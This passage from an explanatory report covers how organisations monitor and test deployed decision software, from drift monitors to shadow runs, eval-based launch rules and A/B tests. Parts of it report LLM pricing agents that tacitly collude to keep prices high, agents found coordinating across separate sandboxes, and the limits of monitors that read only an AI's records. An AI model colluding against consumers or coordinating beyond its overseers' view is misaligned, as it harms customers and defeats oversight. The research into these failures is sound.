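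Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers, and none confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. The evidence that something changed is strong, because the alarm required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. But the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and neither would necessarily change a decision about a rent grant. The test also works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did.

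The log-probability test needs fewer resources than replaying the letters, and is therefore best used to decide when a replay is needed. If the log probabilities jump, the city can replay its frozen letters to see whether any categories have changed. *Test Before You Deploy* also recommends blocking an update until it passes the organisation's own tests. This is possible only if the provider lets customers stay on the old version. Otherwise, a city that finds a bad update can only stop using the model or have staff read the letters.

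### The integrated-covariance monitor

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a monitor for policies that react to a continuous cost. It gives a single number for how strongly a policy reacts, which a replay set does not. Their main example is trading software that takes smaller positions when trading is expensive.

Let c be the actual cost, ĉ the forecast cost and Δ = c − ĉ the difference. The software's decision at cost c is π(c). Regret, ℓ, is how much worse the result would be, by the software's own objective, if it acted on the forecast instead of the actual cost. For software that minimises cost plus other terms that don't depend on the cost,

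ℓ = −∫₀¹ Δ × [π(ĉ + uΔ) − π(ĉ)] du

The formula moves the cost gradually from its forecast value (u = 0) to its actual value (u = 1) and adds up how far the decision moves along the way. It works because a small rise in cost raises the minimum total cost in proportion to the size of the current decision.

For example, suppose the forecast is 0, the actual cost is 1, and the software reduces its position by 0.2 for each unit of cost. The reduction grows steadily from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1, so regret is 0.1. Multiplying the whole change in cost by the whole change in the decision gives 0.2, which is twice the regret. That product is never smaller than the regret, and it is exactly double when the decision changes in a straight line. If the forecast is the average cost, then over many periods the average product is the covariance between costs and decisions with its sign reversed, so

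0 ≤ average regret ≤ −Cov(c, π(c))

This makes two versions of the monitor possible. The passive version calculates the covariance from a record of costs and decisions alone. The replay version reruns the software at a series of costs between the forecast and the actual value, holding every other input fixed, and calculates the regret exactly. Neither needs access to the model's internals, so a firm could use the passive version on software it bought.

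High regret means that a lot depends on how the policy reacts to costs, not that the policy is doing badly. A sharp rise in regret therefore suggests that the policy has started to react differently.

#### A simulated test

Aldridge and Krawciw simulated 500 periods of trading. For the first 300, the software reduced its position by 0.2 per unit of cost, then by 1.2. A fixed limit on position size applied throughout, so an ordinary rule check would have shown no violation. The true average regret rose from 0.10 to 0.53. The monitor used the latest 20 periods and raised an alarm when its estimate was 4 standard deviations above its normal level. The replay version raised an alarm after 7 periods and the passive version after 55.

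That single run was unusually bad for the passive version. They repeated the test with 30 sets of random numbers at each setting, and the averages show how the trigger trades delay against false alarms:

| Trigger, in standard deviations | Delay, replay version | Delay, passive version | False-alarm rate, replay version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 periods | 12.5 periods | 2.3% |
| 4 | 5.5 periods | 16.3 periods | 1.0% |
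| 5 | 8.3 periods | 25.3 periods | 0.3% |

The replay version is about three times as fast as the passive version because it compares each decision with what the same software would have done at a different cost. This comparison cancels out everything else that affects the decision, which the passive version has to average out.

A second simulation resembles the city's drift. A bank's fraud software starts to penalise an irrelevant trait that 30% of transactions share, and the bank adjusts the threshold to keep its overall decline rate at 12.5%. The share of legitimate customers who are declined rises from 11% to 25% among those with the trait and falls to 5% among the rest. Over 200 batches of 1,000 transactions, the overall decline rate, fraud losses and total regret trigger no alarm, but the ratio of regret to covariance triggers one after 13 batches. This ratio falls when wrong decisions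 become confidently wrong instead of borderline.

A much simpler monitor that tracked the segment's decline rate would probably have been faster, if the bank had known which segment to watch. The segment had about 300 transactions in each batch, so chance would move a decline rate of 11% by only about 2 percentage points, and a rise to 25% would stand out in the first batch. The ratio needs no list of segments to watch, but it requires knowing which transactions were fraudulent, and banks learn that weeks later from customers' disputes. Weaker drift is also harder to detect with the ratio. When the penalty was a third smaller, it detected 83% of the changes, after an average of 65 batches.

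All of this evidence is synthetic. Aldridge and Krawciw wrote both the software that drifted and the monitor that detected the drift. They tested only sudden changes, although a policy retrained every month might drift gradually. The formula also assumes that each decision minimises a fixed objective, which may not be true when a caseworker overrides the software. The monitor compares a policy with its validated version, so it would not flag the risk ranking if the city had validated it. The mathematics is convincing and the passive version takes little effort to try, but the detection delays need to be measured on a live system before anyone relies on them.

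### When the records can't settle the question

A monitor that reads only a system's record can't always detect drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, for AI systems that may drift from their intended goal. Suppose two runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but the system has drifted in only one of them. The monitor must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

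In one example, a coding agent is told to update a particular service, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias points to a different service, the agent updates the wrong one, yet every message it sends and receives can be the same as in a correct run. Only information from outside the record of those messages, such as a verified identity for the service, can show which run went wrong.

The argument also applies to drift in the city's risk score. In the earlier example, the city counted only households that entered a shelter, so it recorded 10 cases in group B and missed 10 households that had moved in with relatives. The records would look the same if the risk had fallen to 10% and the score had drifted, so no analysis of the records can distinguish drift from missed cases.

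The proof rules out a monitor that is never wrong, but Li and colleagues accept that statistical monitoring can still be useful when reliable outside information supports it. They also say that anyone applying the proof must show that such a pair of runs could occur in their system. The missing information may be easy to get. The city could phone 30 of the 90 group B households that its records list as housed. If 10 of the 90 had in fact moved in with relatives, the calls would have almost a 99% chance of reaching at least one of them.

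## Can checks on single decisions reveal emergent behaviour?

Some failures don't show up in any single household's record, even when every record is accurate. Suppose each of the city's 100 rent grants goes to a household that would benefit if nobody else received one. If all 100 households then compete for the same few flats, the grants may raise rents instead of preventing homelessness. This is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that arises from interactions between parts, systems or people and that nobody specified in any part.

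Organisations mostly rely on validating each model before launch and limiting each action with a rules engine. There is a good argument that this is enough. If no action can cause more than a set amount of damage, the total damage can't exceed that amount multiplied by the number of actions. The organisation can therefore limit the damage without predicting how the system will fail.

But the total can still be very large. A customer service agent that may give refunds of up to $100 could give 1,000 of them in a day and lose $100,000 without breaking its limit. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore propose a further limit on the total over a period:

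v(a) ≤ κ for each action a, and Σ v(a) ≤ K over the period

Here v(a) is the size of the action. If K is $5,000, the agent has to stop after 50 full refunds. They would also add up the totals of agents that share a vendor's model, since one bad update could affect them all.

Limits on totals work when the harm is a sum of money, but not when it depends on how the parts of a system interact. In a hypothetical example from Aldridge and Krawciw, a bank uses an outside company's language model to summarise suspicious payments. The model should receive only a transaction number and a risk score, but a later change also sends it the payment's memo field, which may contain a full account number. Every component still works as designed, but the bank is leaking regulated data. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a list of forbidden data fields for each connection, and tests that run through the whole pipeline.

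The dispute is about whether anyone can judge the harm of one action without knowing about the other actions. Research on policing, pricing and trading gives examples where this is impossible.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions determine the data it later learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer patrols two areas, each with its own colour. Every day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

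Suppose an officer's visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area 1 and an 11% chance in area 2. Each crime found in area 2 makes another visit there more likely, so a small difference in crime leads to a growing difference in visits. In the long run the officer never goes to area 1, even though it has 48% of the crime.

Even when two districts are identical, the split of visits between them depends on luck. Suppose the city's 200 households live in two districts with the same 25% risk of homelessness, and the software sends outreach workers where they have found households at risk before. If the software starts with one recorded case in each district, the first district's long-run share of visits is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A reviewer who examined one day's visit would find nothing wrong, because every recorded case is real and the software follows its records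 correctly.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100%. Reports from residents reduce the problem because they arrive regardless of where officers patrol. When reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, which is only a small error, but this result assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

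The remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other area. This serves the same purpose as propensity weights in off-policy evaluation. The remedy brought the urn close to the right split. It also did so in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, but with more noise. Neither test involved a live police force, and the remedy may fail if officers notice crime more readily in some places than others.

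### Pricing agents that avoid competing

Separate systems can also produce a harmful result by reacting to one another. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, but only its own sales and profits. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, their instructions didn't suggest cooperating, and they could communicate only through their prices.

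Prices settled above the competitive level, meaning the prices that would result if each firm maximised its profit in a single round. This happened with two sets of instructions, one that emphasised profit and one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first set led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

To test why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulation. The agent set substantially higher prices, so text about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. They report similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

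Collusion is much weaker in some markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with an open-source model and varied the agents. An agent is patient if its instructions give it a long time horizon.

| Agents in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
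| One agent with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using a variety of models is not a dependable safeguard against collusion, since differences in model size had almost no effect. The two papers also partly disagree. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion broke down when a language model faced a simpler learning algorithm, but Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when firms use different kinds of pricing agents.

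*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) adds field evidence on older pricing software, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set prices. In a working paper from the same project, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did.

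Higher margins don't prove collusion, but this pattern is hard to explain without interaction between the stations. Testing the software at one station whose competitor didn't use it would have found no effect on margins.

### Funds that lose money together

Crowding occurs when many similar systems act on the same information at the same time. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate it with a simulation of two trading agents. Agent i's return in period t is

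r_i,t = μ + βF_t + √(1 − β²) ε_i,t

F is a signal that both agents use, such as a news feed, and ε is random variation that is separate for each agent. μ is the average return, and β is the weight on the shared signal, so the correlation between the two returns is β². A drawdown is any period with a return below zero.

| | Calm market | Market under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each agent has a drawdown | 60% | 85% |
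| Weight on the shared signal, β | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between returns | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Chance that both have a drawdown | 39.2% | 79.3% |
| The same chance if the agents were independent | 36% | 72% |

Aldridge and Krawciw chose the simulation's values of μ and β to produce 39.2% and 79.3%, then confirmed the match with a million random draws, so these figures are not evidence about real funds. The last row of the table, calculated by simple multiplication, shows that the figures also exaggerate the role of crowding. Most of the increase comes from the assumption that each agent is more likely to lose money under stress. The shared signal adds only 3 percentage points in the calm market and 7 under stress.

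The effect would be much larger with more agents. Under the same stress assumptions, ten agents would all lose money together about 65% of the time, compared with 20% if they were independent. A regulator would worry far more about ten funds than about two, because ten selling at once can push prices down and cause further losses.

Aldridge and Krawciw cite a precedent from August 2007, before modern AI. One or more large funds had to sell shares quickly, and the falling prices spread losses to other funds that had independently built similar portfolios. They expect a similar problem in fraud detection, where many banks buy scores from the same few vendors. If one bank wrongly declines a customer, the customer can normally use another card, but a faulty update to a shared score could make every bank that uses it decline the same customer.

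### Simulated drift in language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents may also change gradually as they work together. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index of 12 measures to track such changes, including how often agents agree and how far their sequences of tool calls have moved from the original pattern. The index runs from 0 to 1 and triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions each.

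Rath reports that drift cut the rate of successful tasks from 87.3% to 50.6% across 847 simulated workflows. The paper contains no field data, although its references to "our data" and to observation windows of up to 18 months suggest that real companies were observed. The decline depends on how Rath programmed the simulated agents to behave, so it can't show how often real agents drift or how badly.

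Part of the result is also circular. Rath finds that drifting systems need about three times as many human interventions as stable ones, but the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures that define drift. The index uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline, so, like other drift monitors, it could miss an agent that was wrong from the start.

The most useful idea in the paper is to test agents over hundreds of interactions. In the simulation, tests of fewer than 50 turns caught only a quarter of the cases that eventually drifted. Real agents may behave differently, but a company could check this by running longer tests before launch.

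### Looking beyond single decisions

The simplest way to start is to track metrics for the whole population. The police could track each area's share of patrols, and the city could track rents for all tenants, including those who never applied for a grant. But an average can hide harm to one group, as the overall decline rate did in the simulation of fraud software. A price metric also needs a benchmark. Prices converge under honest competition too, so Keppo and colleagues check both whether prices have converged and whether they are above the competitive level. They could calculate that level exactly because they had designed the market, but a regulator would have to estimate it.

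Another approach is to look for correlation between units that should be independent. The calm market's correlation is 0.21, and an analyst would need about 170 periods of returns to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result would be a poor guide to a crisis, when the correlation in the simulation is 0.81. The correlation may also have an outside cause, such as a recession that hurts every fund at once. The larger obstacle is that no fund can see its rivals' returns as they happen. Aldridge and Krawciw would have firms disclose which data feeds and vendors they depend on, which would let a supervisor spot shared dependence before it causes losses.

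Reviewing whole sequences of actions can reveal patterns that a limit on each action misses, such as 30 refunds of $90 to the same customer. The reviewer has to choose how far back to look, and a review of one day won't show a pattern spread over months. Reading one agent's actions at a time can also miss coordination between agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found such coordination among OpenAI agents running in separate sandboxes in July 2026.

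A randomly held-out group can reveal harm even if nobody knows the cause. In the patrol example, the police could ignore the software on a random 10% of days and choose the area by coin toss. Each area would then get about 18 visits a year, giving an 85% chance of finding at least one crime in the area the software had stopped choosing. But 18 visits would be far too few to tell a 10% crime rate from an 11% one. The comparison also fails if the system affects the held-out group, as it would if rent grants pushed up rents for everyone.

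Complaints and incident reports can uncover problems that nobody thought to measure, but they work best when people know something has gone wrong. A customer whose card stops working will probably complain, but a driver who pays too much at every local petrol station has no reason to suspect the pricing software. Staff who resolve complaints one at a time may also miss what the cases have in common, so somebody needs to read the complaints together.

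All the other methods require someone to choose what to count, whom to compare or which outcomes to record, so they can miss a pattern that nobody thought of. Exploratory analysis helps a little. Fish and colleagues grouped the sentences in their agents' written plans by meaning. Agents given the instructions that led to higher prices wrote more about maintaining prices and reacting to the competitor, while those given the other instructions wrote more about undercutting. To test whether such differences affected prices, the researchers implanted sentences about undercutting and reran the simulation, and prices fell. An organisation can't rewind a live market, so it would have to check a suspected pattern against new data.

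## Can a shadow run replace a live trial?

A live trial exposes people to a policy that may be worse than the old one. In shadow mode, an organisation runs a candidate policy on live cases and records the actions it proposes, but nobody carries them out. This is a safe way to find software faults and check predictions. But it can't measure the effect of an action that nobody took, so it can replace a trial only if that effect is already known or too small to matter.

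### How a shadow run works

A shadow run has six steps:

1. Copy each live case to the candidate policy, with the data the live system has at that moment.
2. Block side effects. The candidate must not be able to pay a grant, send a letter or change a record that the live system reads.
3. Log the action each policy chooses, along with the time and the software version.
4. Examine the cases on which the two policies disagree.
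5. Wait for the outcomes.
6. Apply a pass rule that the organisation fixed before the run began.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives code for the logging step. The code also records whether a safety check would have allowed the candidate's action, and why. The only outcome in the log is the one that followed the live system's action.

Setting the pass rule early keeps a team from ending the run as soon as the results look good. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives a rule for software that starts the next step of a task before the previous one has finished. Each link between steps needs at least 100 trials in shadow mode, and its estimated success rate must be stable over the last 50. This rule determines when a team has enough data, but a stable success rate can still be low, so the team also has to decide how high the rate should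 be.

Live cases often reveal faults that earlier tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for plausible but faulty output from a language-model agent. On its first live run, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings that roughly ten content sources had good reason to repeat. The alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed the problem the same day. They then ran the monitor in shadow mode for 26 days, using preset rules for excluding days. It raised no alarms, but that result is still compatible with false alarms on up to about 11% of days. The shadow run also doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fault, because there may not have been one during that period.

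*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow mode with tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. The sandbox found about 48 faults per run of the experiment, and shadow mode found another 25. Eight of those 25 involved unstable retries, which the sandbox missed entirely because they depended on live timing.

### A shadow run for rental assistance

Tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, normally have to ask for help and join a waiting list. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that assesses every tenant with a recent eviction case, including those who have not asked for help. It lists the 100 people most likely to use homelessness services within 12 months, since the county can help at most 100 people a month.

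On past data, about 20% of the people on the model's lists went on to use those services. The figure was 15% for a simple rule that picked the people who had been homeless most recently, and 2% for tenants facing eviction in general.

Tests on past data can overstate accuracy because the records may include information added after the prediction date. Early in the project, a field showing whether a tenant's age was on file turned out to be a strong predictor of homelessness. The county had filled in some missing ages when people came for help later, so the field reflected the outcome it was being used to predict. A shadow run rules out this error because the later data don't exist yet when the predictions are made.

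The shadow run began on 1 September 2022 with a list of 100 people, and the county kept distributing aid as before. By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. Of those, 17 had neither asked for rental assistance nor received it. The run therefore confirmed on live data that the model could find high-risk people whom the county was missing.

The result did not show that the model was better than the simple rule. With only 100 people, a result of 22 is consistent with a true rate between about 15% and 31%, and the simple rule's 15% is at the edge of that range.

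The run also did not show that money would have kept any of the 100 people housed. The county's usual process gave assistance to 12 of them, and 4 of those 12 used homelessness services, compared with 18 of the other 88. Twelve people are too few to support a conclusion, and those who asked for help may have been in worse circumstances than the rest. If the assistance did help some of the 12, more than 22 of the 100 would have used homelessness services without it.

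#### Would the money have helped?

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that financial help can be very effective at preventing homelessness. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a randomised trial that offered people at imminent risk an average of nearly $2,000. The offer lowered homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1%, with larger effects for people who had been homeless before and for people without children.

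Allegheny County's own pilot gave officials a different impression. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, the director of human services says that money often keeps families with children housed, but that people at very high risk probably need other support as well. The randomised trial is stronger evidence than this impression, but its participants faced far less risk than the people on Allegheny's list, many of whom have had mental health crises. It is still unclear whether the list identifies the people whom money helps most.

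A trial that Vajiac and colleagues planned in Allegheny County could settle this, but they worried about refusing aid to eligible people who would otherwise have received it. They considered using a comparison group of people who happened to call when funds had run out. No results seem to have appeared, and in 2025 *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* described the trial as still being designed.

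Officials have reported that many people who received help in the pilot are still housed. That alone is weak evidence that the help worked, because 78 of the 100 people in the shadow run didn't use homelessness services, though only 12 of the 100 had received assistance.

Los Angeles has a similar programme, which uses predictive models to find people at risk of homelessness and offers them money and a caseworker. The Wave's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study* reports that the 335 people who enrolled in its pilot were 71% less likely to enter a shelter than 1,285 eligible people who didn't. The two groups were not assigned at random, and people who enrol may be easier to reach or better able to cope. California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* lists the full study as ongoing, and Los Angeles County (2025) expects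 results from a randomised trial in 2027.

### The outcome that never happens

The city with the rent grants can't learn from a shadow run whether to change its policy. Suppose its live system ranks households by risk, so every grant goes to group A, while the candidate system would give them all to group B.

| | Live action | Candidate's action | Homelessness in the records | Homelessness under the candidate |
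|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Grant | No grant | 27% | 30% |
| Group B | No grant | Grant | 20% | 8% |

The shadow run can confirm that 20% of group B becomes homeless without a grant. It can't show that a grant would lower that risk to 8%, because no household in group B receives one. The city would record 47 cases of homelessness over the year without learning that the candidate would have reduced the total to 38. If a grant lowered group B's risk only to 19%, the records would be the same, but the candidate would lead to 49 cases. A longer shadow run would not distinguish these two possibilities.

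*FSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost of training language models, gave four policies the same 150 intervals of data from real logs. Two policies recommended all three available kinds of action at some point, one recommended two kinds, and one recommended only one. The reported computing time is still identical for all four, at about 974 seconds, because it comes from what happened during the original run. The paper therefore keeps these results separate from those of actions that were carried out.

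A shadow run can at least show the largest effect a candidate could have. If the candidate would move only 2 of the city's grants, the yearly total could rise or fall by at most 2 cases, as long as a grant never harms the household that gets it or affects other households. The city could reasonably make such a small change without a trial.

Shadow mode also hides the candidate's advice from staff, which is useful for checking a forecast. The hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model without showing anyone the scores could be sure that the scores hadn't changed anyone's treatment. But a shadow run can't show how staff would react to the advice. A shadow run of the Swiss employment software would have recorded thousands of recommendations without revealing that caseworkers would ignore them.

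### Filling the gap with a prediction

One way to judge the candidate is to predict the cost of the action it proposed. Bista does this with a shadow-risk score for software that controls communication networks:

Shadow risk = Ĉ(X, candidate's action) − Ĉ(X, live action)

Ĉ is the predicted cost of taking an action on case X. A positive score means the candidate's action has a higher predicted cost than the live one. Bista recommends staying in shadow mode until the score is stable across traffic levels and kinds of failure.

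The score is only as reliable as the cost model, which can fit every live record and still give the score the wrong sign. In an example with one household from each group, the cost is the expected number of homeless households.

| | Live policy | Candidate | Shadow risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.47 | 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Risks from the cost model | 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.47 | 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 | +0.01 |

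The cost model in this example learned the effect of grants from group A, where they lower the risk by a tenth, from 30% to 27%. It applies the same reduction to group B, so it predicts a risk of 18% there instead of 8%. Its predictions for the live policy are perfect. The score would stay at +0.01 every year, and the city would reject a policy that prevents 9 more cases a year.

Bista makes shadow mode the fourth of six stages, after tests in a simulator and before a limited live launch that the operator can reverse.

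### Tasks with several steps

A rent grant is a single decision, but a language-model agent may take many steps to finish a task, and each step affects what it sees next. Suppose a live agent helping to process grant applications asks an applicant for a pay slip, while the candidate would phone the landlord. In shadow mode the call never takes place, so at the next step the candidate receives the pay slip instead of the landlord's answer.

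Small differences between the candidate and the live agent add up quickly over a task with many steps. If the two agree on 90% of steps, and disagreements are independent, the candidate would follow the live agent's path through a ten-step task only 35% of the time. In the other 65% of tasks, the shadow run tests the candidate on at least one situation that its own actions might never have created, and omits the situations that its actions would have created.

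*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, explains when saved runs are enough to test a policy. An organisation can replay them to test a policy that acts only at the end, such as a rule for deciding whether a person should review the finished work. If the policy acts earlier and changes what the agent does next, the organisation has to run the policy or simulate it. Simulation raises the earlier problem again, because somebody has to predict what the landlord would have said.

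### Deciding from randomised logs

The strongest case for skipping a separate live test comes from systems that continually randomise some of their decisions. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which chooses things like the top story on a news website. For each decision, the service records the case, the action, the result and the probability of choosing that action. It can then use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how any other policy would have performed, as long as the system sometimes took the actions that policy would take.

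This uses data far more efficiently than A/B testing, in which each policy has to collect its own data. If a team wants to compare K policies, the amount of data it needs for A/B tests grows roughly in proportion to K. With randomised logs, one record helps to evaluate every policy that would have taken the same action, so the amount grows in proportion to

log(K) / ε

where ε is the lowest probability that the system gives to any action. Agarwal and colleagues say that a team could evaluate a billion policies with the data from 21 A/B tests.

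The estimates are also fast. On the MSN home page, the service waited ten minutes to see whether a reader clicked on a story, and released a new model every five minutes. Operators could see how a candidate policy would have performed before launching it. They could also set the system to return to an earlier policy if the current one fell too far behind.

This is a convincing argument against running a new trial for every candidate, but the random decisions are themselves a live experiment. MSN's system chose stories at random a third of the time, and real readers saw them. Showing a reader a dull story does little harm, but if a city gives a grant to the wrong household, another household may lose its home. The city would also have to wait a year for each outcome. In the earlier example of random grants, it could use only 20 of its 200 households to evaluate giving every grant to group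 B.

The method also assumes that past and future cases are alike, although breaking news could change what MSN's readers wanted within hours. It needs an accurate record of the software's own choice. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a log that paired the editor's choice with the software's probability would have produced wrong estimates. Caseworkers who override recommendations could cause the same error.

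MSN ran A/B tests before it made the service its default. Clicks rose by more than 25% over two weeks on one part of the page, and by 5.3% in tests on a busier part. Readers also visited at least as often and stayed at least as long as before, so the extra clicks didn't reduce longer-term interest.

### When offline tests predict live results

Companies that build products on language models often test a change offline, with an "eval" that scores the product's answers to a set of tasks. Another language model may act as the judge. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a good eval result justifies launching a change without an A/B test.

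Even if a judge agrees with human reviewers, the team still needs to know whether changes that raise the eval score also tend to improve the live outcome, and by how much. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy. The idea comes from medicine, where a blood test may predict which patients will live longest even though drugs that improve the test result don't extend anyone's life.

A team can measure trial-level surrogacy only from past changes that have both an eval result and an A/B test. Let X be a new change's measured effect on the eval, and let τ be its unknown effect on the live outcome. For an acceptable risk of error α, the rule is:

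- Ship the change if P(τ ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Kill it if P(τ > 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Run an A/B test in all other cases.

Schultzberg uses an invented customer-support agent as an example. The eval measures how often its replies are correct, and the live outcome is how often it solves a customer's problem without human help. An eval gain of 2.94 percentage points predicts a live gain of about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. That leaves a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. With α at 10%, the team therefore ships changes that gain more than 2.94 points on the eval and rejects those that lose more than 3.02. Under this rule, the team ships 14% of changes and rejects 6% without a live test, and the other 80% still need an A/B test.

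#### Noise and biased judges

Random error can hide a useful eval. In the same example, differences in the true eval effects explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects, so R² is 0.6. But the team sees only estimates. Real differences between changes account for 80% of the variation in the measured eval effects, and for 50% of the variation in the A/B results. The R² that the team calculates is therefore

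0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The team can correct for this by subtracting the variation expected from noise, which it can estimate from the sample sizes. In Schultzberg's simulations, this removed most of the error.

A biased judge is harder to deal with because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the judge overlooks 10% of the correct replies from the old version and 13% of those from the new one. A real improvement of 2 points then looks like a decline of 0.25 points. A team can find this bias by having people check replies from both versions.

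The past changes must also resemble the new one. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change. The eval predicts nothing within either kind, but combining them gives an R² of 0.81. A team should therefore define the kind of change before it looks at the results.

It also needs a long history of past changes. With α at 5% and 100 past changes, one in five simulated teams ended up with a rule that exceeded the 5% limit on harmful launches. With 400 past changes, 6% of teams did. A large software company might collect 400, but a city that changed its grant policy once a year would need 100 years to collect 100.

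#### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on old A/B tests from Upworthy, an American website that compared headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 changes of headline, R² was only 0.023 after the correction for noise. Under the rule, a headline could ship without an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points. This was impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes still needed a test.

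The judge rated clarity, and a clear headline may get fewer clicks than one that leaves readers curious. The result shows that precise measurement doesn't help when an eval measures the wrong thing. It doesn't show that evals are generally useless. The rule also failed safely, since a weak relationship led to more tests and no launches.

### Audits after launch

Once a team ships changes with high eval scores without an A/B test, it no longer learns how those changes affect customers, and its evidence for skipping the test gradually goes out of date. This is a version of the selective labels problem. If high scores stop leading to better service, the remaining A/B tests may not show it, because they cover only changes with middling scores.

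Schultzberg's solution is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. These audit experiments have to be chosen at random because a team that audited only the launches it doubted would get a distorted picture. Teams can also audit changes that the rule would kill in the same way.

Audits find problems slowly when launches are rare. If the team with the support agent considers 200 changes a year, it ships about 28, and auditing a quarter of them gives 7 results. If the eval had stopped predicting anything at all, those 7 results would have roughly a 70% chance of revealing it, given the example's figures. A partial decline would take longer to find. Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open.

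The city could use a similar lottery before it changes its policy. Suppose it kept ranking households by risk but each year gave 10 of its 100 grants to group B households chosen by lot. It should expect 0.9 fewer cases of homelessness a year, and it would have its first records of group B households with grants. With only 10 such households a year, it would need about eight years to have an 80% chance of showing that grants help group B.

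## Does an A/B test measure the effects that matter?

Giving ten grants by lottery would show what a grant does for a household in group B. An A/B test addresses the broader question of whether a new policy as a whole leads to better outcomes than the current one. The organisation assigns live cases at random to one policy or the other and compares the results. Random assignment should make the two sets of cases alike in other ways on average. But the test covers only the outcomes that the organisation chose to record while it ran, and it can mislead if the treatment of one set affects the other.

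### Planning the test

Suppose the city ranks households by risk, so every grant goes to group A, and it wants to test giving the grants to group B instead. It should write down its plan before the test starts.

| Choice | The city's plan |
|---|---|
| Unit of assignment | The household, which stays under the same policy if it applies again |
| Primary outcome | Whether the household becomes homeless within 12 months |
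| Guardrail metrics | Homelessness in group A, and the wait for a decision |
| Sample size | About 1,290 households under each policy |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, once every household has a 12-month outcome; an earlier halt only for serious harm |
| Rollout | 10% of households under the new policy at first, then 50% |

If the city assigned applications instead of households, a household that applied twice could come under both policies, and nobody could tell which policy had affected it. The city should also count households rather than people, because all four members of a family of four lose their home together.

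*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) recommends agreeing on one main measure, since a change often improves one thing and worsens another. In one of its examples, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tested adverts with extra links to pages on the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of users' engagement got worse. Showing fewer adverts on each page removed the harm to users and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year. Bing's engagement measures served as guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not worsen.

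A guardrail works only if the test is large enough to detect the harm. Moving the grants to group B raises homelessness in group A from 27% to 30%. With about 645 group A households under each policy, the test would have only a 22% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. The city could instead set the largest increase it would accept and launch the policy only if the results rule out anything larger. This standard is much harder to meet, but it keeps the city from treating a policy as safe just because the test was too small to detect harm.

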